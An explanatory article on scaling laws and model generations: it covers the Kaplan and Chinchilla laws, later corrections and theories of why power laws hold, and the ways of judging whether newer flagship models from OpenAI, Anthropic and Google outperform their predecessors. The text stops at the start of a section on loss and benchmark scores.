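# Scaling laws and model generations: do newer flagship AI models reliably outperform earlier ones?

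## What is compared when a new model replaces an old one?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of examples. People use it to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Developers sell these models in families, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A family's flagship is its most capable model available to the general public at a given date. Flagships change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a community-run tracker of software release and retirement dates.

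Many people expect each new model to be better than the one it replaces, partly because of scaling laws. These are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as developers put more resources into training it.

### How developers build and test a model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google documentation that Apidog reposts. Developers charge by the token.

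Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and training adjusts them. Large models have billions. Meta included the count in the names of its first LLaMA models, released in February 2023 with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability scale, scores them at 96, 100, 107 and 110. These scores rise with size, but models of the same size can score differently. Cerebras-GPT-13B, released a month later, has as many parameters as LLaMA-13B, but Epoch AI's rough estimate of its score is 82.

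Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer with a bigger compute budget can train a bigger model, use more text, or do both.

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss is the average over a large sample of text, measured in nats per token, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5 per cent (e⁻²), and one with a loss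 of 1.9 gives it about 15 per cent.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the developer runs the model over huge quantities of text and adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. The classic scaling laws describe this stage. A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant through example answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Two models with identical pretraining can therefore behave very differently when released, and the pretraining loss does not measure the difference.

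Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both from September 2024, as the first. Most current models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much of this work they do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists six levels for GPT-6.1 Terra, from "none" to "max". The setting can greatly affect the price. Simon Willison, a programmer who asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, paid 11.55 cents for GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing at high effort and 88.71 cents at max (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

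Developers and outside testers mostly compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it, which Anthropic's *Claude models explained* calls saturation. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is close to that point. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0 per cent and the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 94.6 in the results accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

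A benchmark score is also an estimate, since other questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Testers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times, about nine in ten of their 90 per cent intervals would contain the true value. For a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the interval runs from roughly 62 to 78 per cent. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158.67, with an interval from 156.41 to 161.45, and GPT-5.4 at 156.49, with an interval from 154.63 to 158.35. The ranges overlap, and although GPT-5.5 is probably stronger, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the 2.2 points between the estimates.

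### Families, tiers and version numbers

Developers sell several models of a family side by side, in tiers that trade capability against price and speed. At the beginning of December 2026 the three largest American line-ups looked like this, with the flagship's price in US dollars per million tokens of input and of output:

| Developer | Flagship | Price (input / output) | Cheaper tiers, in descending order |
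|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as meant for "your hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". Prices within a family can vary widely. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million input tokens at $8 for Fable 5.2 and from 10 cents for Haiku 5.5. Google Cloud's *Google models* shows that Google also still sells older models under its previous tier names, Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite.

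Because the definition of a flagship refers to the general public, a company's strongest model may not be its flagship. Google unveiled Carbon on 28 October 2026 but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It released the model generally on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), so for thirteen days the strongest Gemini model was not yet the flagship. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable, which has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is available only to approved organisations.

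Developers number successive models. A generation is a large step, such as GPT-5 to GPT-6, and a point release is a smaller one, such as GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The smallest unit is the snapshot, a version of a model with its parameters frozen. Anthropic used to include the snapshot's date in the model's identifier, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. It has left the date out since its 4.6 generation, but each identifier still refers to one fixed set of parameters, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains. Changes to the surrounding software (request routing, safety filters, token selection) can still alter the model's behaviour slightly. Google also offers names ending in "latest", which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, so a customer who uses such a name can get a different model without changing any code.

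Version numbers are product names, not units of measurement, and readers can't infer a model's parameter count or training budget from them. Almost 29 months separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, but only one week separates GPT-6 Sol from GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, two months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI gives the two nearly equal scores. Anthropic released two different models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Their scores differ by 4.3 points on Epoch AI's scale, about twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google replaced one Gemini 4 flagship with another without changing the version number. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first on 30 September, and Gemini 4 Carbon replaced it six weeks later. Google Cloud's list gives the two models identical descriptions.

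Renaming makes it even harder to tell which model succeeds which. Opus was Anthropic's top tier until June 2026, when the company placed a new tier, Fable, above it. The future of Opus was uncertain for a while, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls it the "once-flagship Opus line". Opus 5 followed in July. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.8 at 157.7, Fable 5 at 162.5 and Opus 5 at 161.6, in order of release. Opus 5 is therefore about four points above the previous Opus but slightly below Fable 5, the best Claude model already available, by a margin well within the error. Anthropic concedes that Fable's benchmark scores are often similar to those of Opus, and bases its case for the higher tier partly on qualities such as wisdom, creativity and writing.

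OpenAI also moved the Sol name down its range. Its catalogue, *Models*, listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship in August 2026. In September OpenAI introduced Astra above Sol, and GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two Sol models therefore means comparing a mid-priced model with a former flagship, although their names suggest they hold the same position.

Developers' advice on replacements is another way to identify a model's successor, and the model they suggest is often from a lower tier. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, to customers still on GPT-4o, which was its flagship in 2024. Since 1 December 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notices. Anthropic now attaches a "line" field to each model so that customers' software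 doesn't have to infer its lineage from the name, but warns that the field may be empty.

The simplest method is to compare each flagship with the one it replaced, in order of public release. But this counts a move into a more expensive tier, like the one from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, as ordinary progress.

### Four meanings of "reliably outperforms"

Even when the right two models are compared, the claim that the new one is better can be weak or very strong.

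A claim that a new model is better may mean only that it has a higher average over many tests. Epoch AI's scale and the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis both provide such averages. The size of the gain depends heavily on which tests are included. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-6 Astra barely beats GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, by 61.2 to 60.9, but leads by 57.9 to 37.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Scores from different versions of an index also can't be compared. GPT-6 Astra's 61.2 is from version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, while Franzen gives the same model 57 on version 5.0, which has harder tests.

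A stricter claim is that the new model does at least as well on every kind of task, such as coding, factual recall, writing and following instructions. An average score can rise while the score on one kind of task falls. Carbon ranked first on the Intelligence Index with 59 points, but it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. That is, it more often gave a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

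An even stricter standard requires the new model to answer correctly every question that the old one got right. Suppose the old model solves 80 of 100 problems and the new one solves 85. The new one may have kept all 80 and added five, or it may have lost ten and gained fifteen. Testers need a record of the individual answers to tell these cases apart. Because models pick their tokens partly at random, testers also have to ask each question several times to avoid mistaking chance for a loss of ability.

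A model that met the item-by-item standard would also meet the two looser ones. The remaining standard, which can be combined with any of these, is better performance at the same price and effort. Launch tables seldom make this comparison. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", so they compare models' best results regardless of cost. When OpenAI does report cost, the comparison can favor the new model more. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports the company's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

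Holding price and effort equal is hard. Argon and Carbon have the same price per token, but Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which makes the same task more expensive. Effort labels aren't consistent between models either. At high effort, Willison's pelican drawing cost 18.37 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 11.55 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At max effort, the newer model cost more, at 88.71 cents compared with 63.21, even though OpenAI had cut the price per token by a fifth. One drawing is a tiny sample, but it shows that "max" effort can use different numbers of tokens in different models. Anthropic ships Fable 5.2 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium, so comparing them at their defaults also compares two effort settings.

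Whether new flagship models reliably outperform older ones depends on how the question is interpreted, and much of the disagreement comes from people interpreting it differently.

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as its parameters, training tokens and compute grow. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss follows a smooth curve, which simple formulas fit over a very wide range. A developer can therefore train a few small models, extend the curve, and predict the loss of a large model before training it. The formulas cover only the loss, so expecting steady gains from release to release also means assuming that each new flagship uses more compute than the last, that a lower loss brings better answers, and that post-training keeps the advantage.

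Developers have to commit the money for a large training run before they know what it will produce, so they care whether the gains come. Forecasters care because they extend past trends. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its scale has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the reliability of a projection from that figure depends on how regular the gains are. The average rate of gain is usually enough for this kind of forecast.

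Buyers need the most exacting comparison, and they often cannot choose when to switch. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 down on 11 December 2026, and whatever a customer built on it must run on something else by then. A company whose product depends on a few hundred particular prompts gains little from a higher average score if the new model breaks twenty of them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that, after the launch of GPT-6.2, early testers complained that the model got into unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, despite its strong benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements to the model.

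## What do the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws predict?

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. If the loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

The scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 led to different advice on how to use extra compute. OpenAI's researchers recommended using most of it to add parameters, while DeepMind's recommended increasing parameters and training text in equal proportion.

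### Kaplan's laws and the case for bigger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, mostly trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their text came from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. These contained about 22.9 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million to measure the loss. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion.

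They measured how the loss responds to one resource at a time, with enough of the others that only that one held the model back:

| What limits the model | Fitted exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 0.84 times as high |
| Training tokens | −0.095 | 0.80 times as high |
| Compute, split in the best way | −0.050 | 0.89 times as high |

The paper reports that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, which matches the exponent of −0.076. The compute exponent is the smallest because extra compute is split between more parameters and more tokens. This exponent implies steeply diminishing returns, since halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. The shape of the model mattered much less. With the parameter count held constant, the loss varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of widths and depths.

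Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of additional compute was to grow parameters as compute to the power 0.73 and tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. They derived this split from the shape of their training curves, describing the loss as the sum of a part that shrinks with model size and a part that shrinks with the number of training steps. The exponent for steps was 0.76, ten times the exponent for size, so longer training soon brought little benefit and the remaining compute was better used on a larger model. They recommended stopping when the loss was still about 10 per cent above the level the model would eventually reach.

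Kaplan et al. also knew that the laws had to fail somewhere. Under a pure power law, loss falls towards zero, but no model can predict text perfectly because a sentence can usually continue in several sensible ways. Their equations also contradict each other from roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, where the compute law begins to predict a lower loss than is possible under the data law. They estimated that those numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

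The advice was influential, and parameter counts tripled over the models that followed while the amount of training text barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was also trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion and was trained on 270 billion.

### Chinchilla and the case for more text

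In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked the split of compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths. At every level of compute they then noted which size had the lowest loss. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
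- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes, so that a larger model always read less text. For every budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a valley. A model that was too small could not make use of all the text, and one that was too large had not seen enough of it. The bottom of the valley moved with compute to the power 0.49.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs. It gave an exponent of 0.46.

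All three results are close to one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and be trained on about 3.2 times as much text. In practice, the rule works out to around 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

The fitted formula is the one that most people mean by the Chinchilla scaling law:

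L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. A/N^α is the penalty for having limited parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on limited text. These two penalties together make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

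To test the prediction, DeepMind trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 per cent, compared with 54.4 for Gopher.

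This is strong evidence for the new split, with two weaknesses. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at this scale. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and slightly in its tokens and data mix. Chinchilla's optimiser settings also helped when DeepMind tried them on a 680-million-parameter model, so the split probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by training both models with the same recipe. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's law gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's about 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained one model near each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

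### Deriving the best split, with numbers

If the formula holds, basic calculus gives the best split between parameters and training tokens. Training compute is about C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

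1. A fixed budget C ties the two quantities together, so D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves an equation with one unknown: L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.
2. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero. After multiplying through by N, the condition is αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this point, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one per cent more tokens.
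3. Solving for N gives N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)). The best parameter count therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best token count as C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Putting these back into the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss L − E falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With DeepMind's unrounded exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the exponent in the last step is −0.155. Pearce and Song (2024) derive the same figure in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155) = 0.70, a 30 per cent reduction.

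For Chinchilla's own training budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula predicts the lowest loss for a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The parameter count is close to the 40 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues projected from this fit for Gopher's budget. The parameter penalty is 0.102 nats and the data penalty 0.122, so the reducible loss is 0.224 and the total loss 1.918. With ten times the budget, the best model has 116 billion parameters and is trained on 8.4 trillion tokens, which lowers the reducible loss to 0.157 and the total loss to 1.850.

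The total has fallen by only 3.5 per cent, compared with the 11 per cent in Kaplan's law. Most of this difference comes from the size of the models. For a small model with a loss of 3.0, the reducible part is about 1.31 nats, and removing 30 per cent of it lowers the total by 13 per cent, close to Kaplan's figure. As the loss approaches E, the same 30 per cent is a smaller and smaller share of the whole. Kaplan's formula has no E, so it overshoots when someone extends it far enough. Two tenfold increases from 1.918 would bring the loss down to 1.52, well below the floor of 1.69. (The two teams used different text and different tokens, so their losses are not on exactly the same scale.)

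Pearce and Song show this more carefully. They generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula at Kaplan's small model sizes, counted parameters as Kaplan did, and fitted a power law without a floor. They got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069, near the −0.057 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting for batch size.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by only 70 per cent as much as the one before. In this example, the first lowers it by 0.067 nats, the second by 0.047 and the third by 0.033. The predicted gains never reach zero, but each requires ten times as much compute as the last.

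### Why the two studies disagreed

If compute grows a thousandfold, the optimal model size grows 155-fold with an exponent of 0.73 and 32-fold with an exponent of 0.50. A modest error in the exponent can therefore lead a developer to train a model five times too big.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the run ends. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and measured the loss at intermediate points to estimate the results of shorter runs. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there, so short runs looked worse than they should have. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the best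 model size does not follow a perfectly straight line on the logarithmic graph.

Two papers tested these explanations in 2024, and both found that the schedule mattered little. Pearce and Song traced most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan counted parameters. A language model contains a large table, the embedding, that turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan's team left it out of the count because the trends then looked cleaner. The table is a tiny fraction of a big model but can be most of a small one. By Pearce and Song's estimate, a model with 1 million other parameters has about 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million others has about 20 million. Leaving out the embedding makes this 3.5-fold increase in size look tenfold, so the best size seems to rise much too quickly with compute.

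Applying Kaplan's parameter count and model sizes to DeepMind's formula raised the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. In training runs of five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embedding gave 0.74.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, had a much larger budget. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two sets of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it one step at a time:

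| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Also counting the operations in the model's last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no decay at all | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw measurement was 0.88. Kaplan's team lowered it to 0.73 to allow for the very large batches it had used, a batch being the text a model processes before each adjustment.

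The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as the embedding table, and Kaplan's team left out its operations too. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. That is a tiny part of a large run, but the best run for a small model could be shorter than the warm-up. Small models therefore needed more training text than they otherwise would have, and when the budget grew, nearly all the extra compute went into model size. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the correction DeepMind had thought essential, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final row shows the Chinchilla result reproduced with a constant learning rate.

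The two papers differ on how much of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results the counting explains. Pearce and Song treat it as the main cause, while Porian and colleagues also needed better warm-up and tuning to close the gap. Porian and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their experiment used about a thousand times as much compute, and because Pearce and Song were reproducing Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88. Both papers agree that the errors are specific to small models, where the embedding, the warm-up and the batch size have a large effect. The Chinchilla split was right, and Kaplan's team had extrapolated from models too small to show it.

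### The mistake in Chinchilla's fitted formula

DeepMind's three methods disagreed slightly. The formula recommended a smaller model and more text than the other two, and the gap grew with the compute budget. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) worked out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they read the results of 240 runs off a colour-coded chart in DeepMind's paper, to an accuracy of about 0.01 nats, and refitted the formula.

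Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors in DeepMind's paper. It had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too high for a typical training set of 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's team had also averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop explains why the paper gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of 0.46. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

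Both sets of constants can go through the same derivation at Chinchilla's budget:

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Best parameter count | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Best token count | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Total loss | 1.918 | 1.974 |
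| Total loss with ten times the compute | 1.850 | 1.921 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |

Under the corrected formula, the optimal model is almost exactly the one DeepMind built. The formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 for the original by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, and the three methods now agree. In the corrected forecast, compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss, but the irreducible loss is higher, so there is less to remove. The total loss falls by 2.7 per cent instead of 3.5.

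Some of these constants are uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B, and the standard error of E, the loss floor, is 0.03 nats. The reducible loss at Chinchilla's budget is only 0.157 nats, so an error of 0.03 nats in E changes the reducible loss by about a fifth. The formula predicts the rate of improvement more reliably than how much improvement remains.

A newer criticism is that the equation adds the two penalties, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on 134 of their own combinations of model size and text length and 404 from an earlier project, Farseer. They found that increasing model size and text length together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a power, k,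 fitted to the data. When k is 1, it reduces to the Chinchilla formula.

The change matters most for models far from a balanced split. Within the range of the training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was already below one per cent. On larger runs outside that range, its average error was 5.2 per cent on Meta's own data and 2.5 per cent on Farseer's. The new formula cut the first figure to 0.7 per cent but the second only to 2.3. Errors of this size are as large as the whole reduction in total loss from using ten times the compute at Chinchilla's budget. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter was measured in 2022, at the scales of that time. Videau and colleagues also report that the two formulas' recommended ratios of tokens to parameters diverge, until they differ a hundredfold at the compute budgets of today's largest models.

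The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train smaller models for longer because those are cheaper to run.

### Why the loss follows a power law at all

Kaplan's team had no theory to explain its scaling laws and listed this as a caveat, because without one it is difficult to know when to trust them. Researchers have since proposed several theories, but they disagree about whether the exponents come from properties of the language or of the network.

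The older view is that the power laws come from the data. Word frequencies in any large text follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. If useful facts and skills are distributed similarly, a model that learns the common ones first will make rarer and smaller gains as it continues to learn. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solved a simplified version exactly. Their model predicts each token from the previous one alone, and its limited width forces it to compress the whole vocabulary into a small space. With Zipf-distributed tokens, its excess loss takes the same form as the classical laws, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of English text.

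*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for training data from measurements of the text. Words influence later words, but the influence weakens with distance as a power law with exponent β (a different β from Chinchilla's). A model can detect an influence only if it stands out from random noise. The noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens, so more text lets the model use words further back. The excess loss falls with that distance as a power law with exponent γ, and therefore falls with the number of training tokens as a power law with exponent γ/(2β). The researchers measured β and γ on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, then trained small models from scratch on the same texts. The losses fell at about the predicted rate, with no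 constants adjusted to fit. The theory applies only when the amount of training text is the bottleneck, and it has been tested only at small scale.

The opposing view is that the exponents come from how the networks work and would be much the same for any text. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that a model represents many more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions (the numbers in each of its internal lists), so the features have to overlap, which causes errors. If the model packs in all its features this way, the error halves whenever the number of dimensions doubles, for a wide range of feature frequencies. They found this kind of packing in four families of open models.

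Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, build a complete law from such mechanisms. They argue that the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. They also argue that it falls in inverse proportion to both width and depth. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width times the depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as the inverse cube root of the parameter count. Both Chinchilla exponents should then be one third, and the reducible loss should fall as compute to the power −1/6. Ten times the compute would remove 32 per cent of it, between the 30 and 34 per cent of the two Chinchilla fits. The measured data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third.

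The agreement is good, but much of the evidence comes from the same DeepMind runs, and Liu and Gore left out the runs with too little training text. Their best independent support comes from the Farseer models, which fit equally well. If Liu and Gore are right, a better data mix or network design lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. A developer could then get a better model from the same compute, but the returns to further compute would diminish at the same rate.

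*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports results that fit neither explanation well. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on random walks, which are sequences made by hopping between connected points, in this case on a random graph of about 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed a power law in both parameters and tokens, with far smaller errors than an exponential curve. Power laws in the text therefore can't be necessary. But when the researchers trained on increasingly simplified versions of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neural network alone fixes it. The exponent for data stayed near one half. Their models were tiny, and the larger ones that Liu and Gore have in mind may behave differently.

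Nobody has settled why the laws hold. Forecasters can't yet use theory to predict where the straight line ends, and confidence in extending it rests mainly on how far it has held.

### What the laws hold fixed

Each law describes models that differ only in size, amount of training text and compute. Within a study, researchers keep everything else the same or tune it equally well at every size.

The architecture is one such constant. Both teams fitted their laws to dense transformers, in which every parameter processes every token. Many newer models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula C = 6ND and the fitted constants need changing for those models.

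The laws were also fitted to a particular data mix. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on two other collections and got exponents of 0.50 for ordinary web text and 0.53 for computer code, so the split between model size and training data hardly changed. The constants are more sensitive, and Kaplan's team warned that theirs depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens. Two companies' losses therefore can't be compared unless they use the same tokens and the same test text. DeepMind trained its models on each piece of text at most once, so the formula does not cover a developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old. It also does not cover training a small model on a larger model's outputs.

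The training recipe also matters, and its effect varies with scale. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, a shorter warm-up and better tuning each lowered the loss of the smallest runs by up to 0.5 nats, but hardly helped the largest ones. Letting the learning rate decay became more useful as compute grew. The gain from a change in a small experiment can therefore disappear or grow at full size.

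Consecutive flagships usually differ in several of these ways at once, so an outsider can't use a scaling law to predict how GPT-6 compares with GPT-5 without knowing how much compute each used and how much OpenAI changed the recipe.

The scaling laws predict loss, but users care about other things. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on language tasks, and noted that a smooth loss curve may hide sudden changes in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It still scored lower than Gopher in four of the 57 exam subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. When DeepMind had both models write 25,000 pieces of text without a prompt, their average toxicity scores were almost the same, 0.087 for Chinchilla and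 0.081 for Gopher.

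## Does a lower loss mean higher test scores?

A lower loss usually means a higher average score across many benchmarks. On a single benchmark, the score can rise slowly, jump, stay flat or even fall while the loss decreases smoothly. The pattern depends largely on how testers convert a model's probabilities into a score.

### How a smooth curve becomes a jump or a fall

Suppose a task, such as a long calculation, needs ten correct steps and gives no credit for partial success. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10. The loss on each step is −ln p, so the expected score is e^(−10 × loss).

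| Accuracy per step | Loss per step (nats) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

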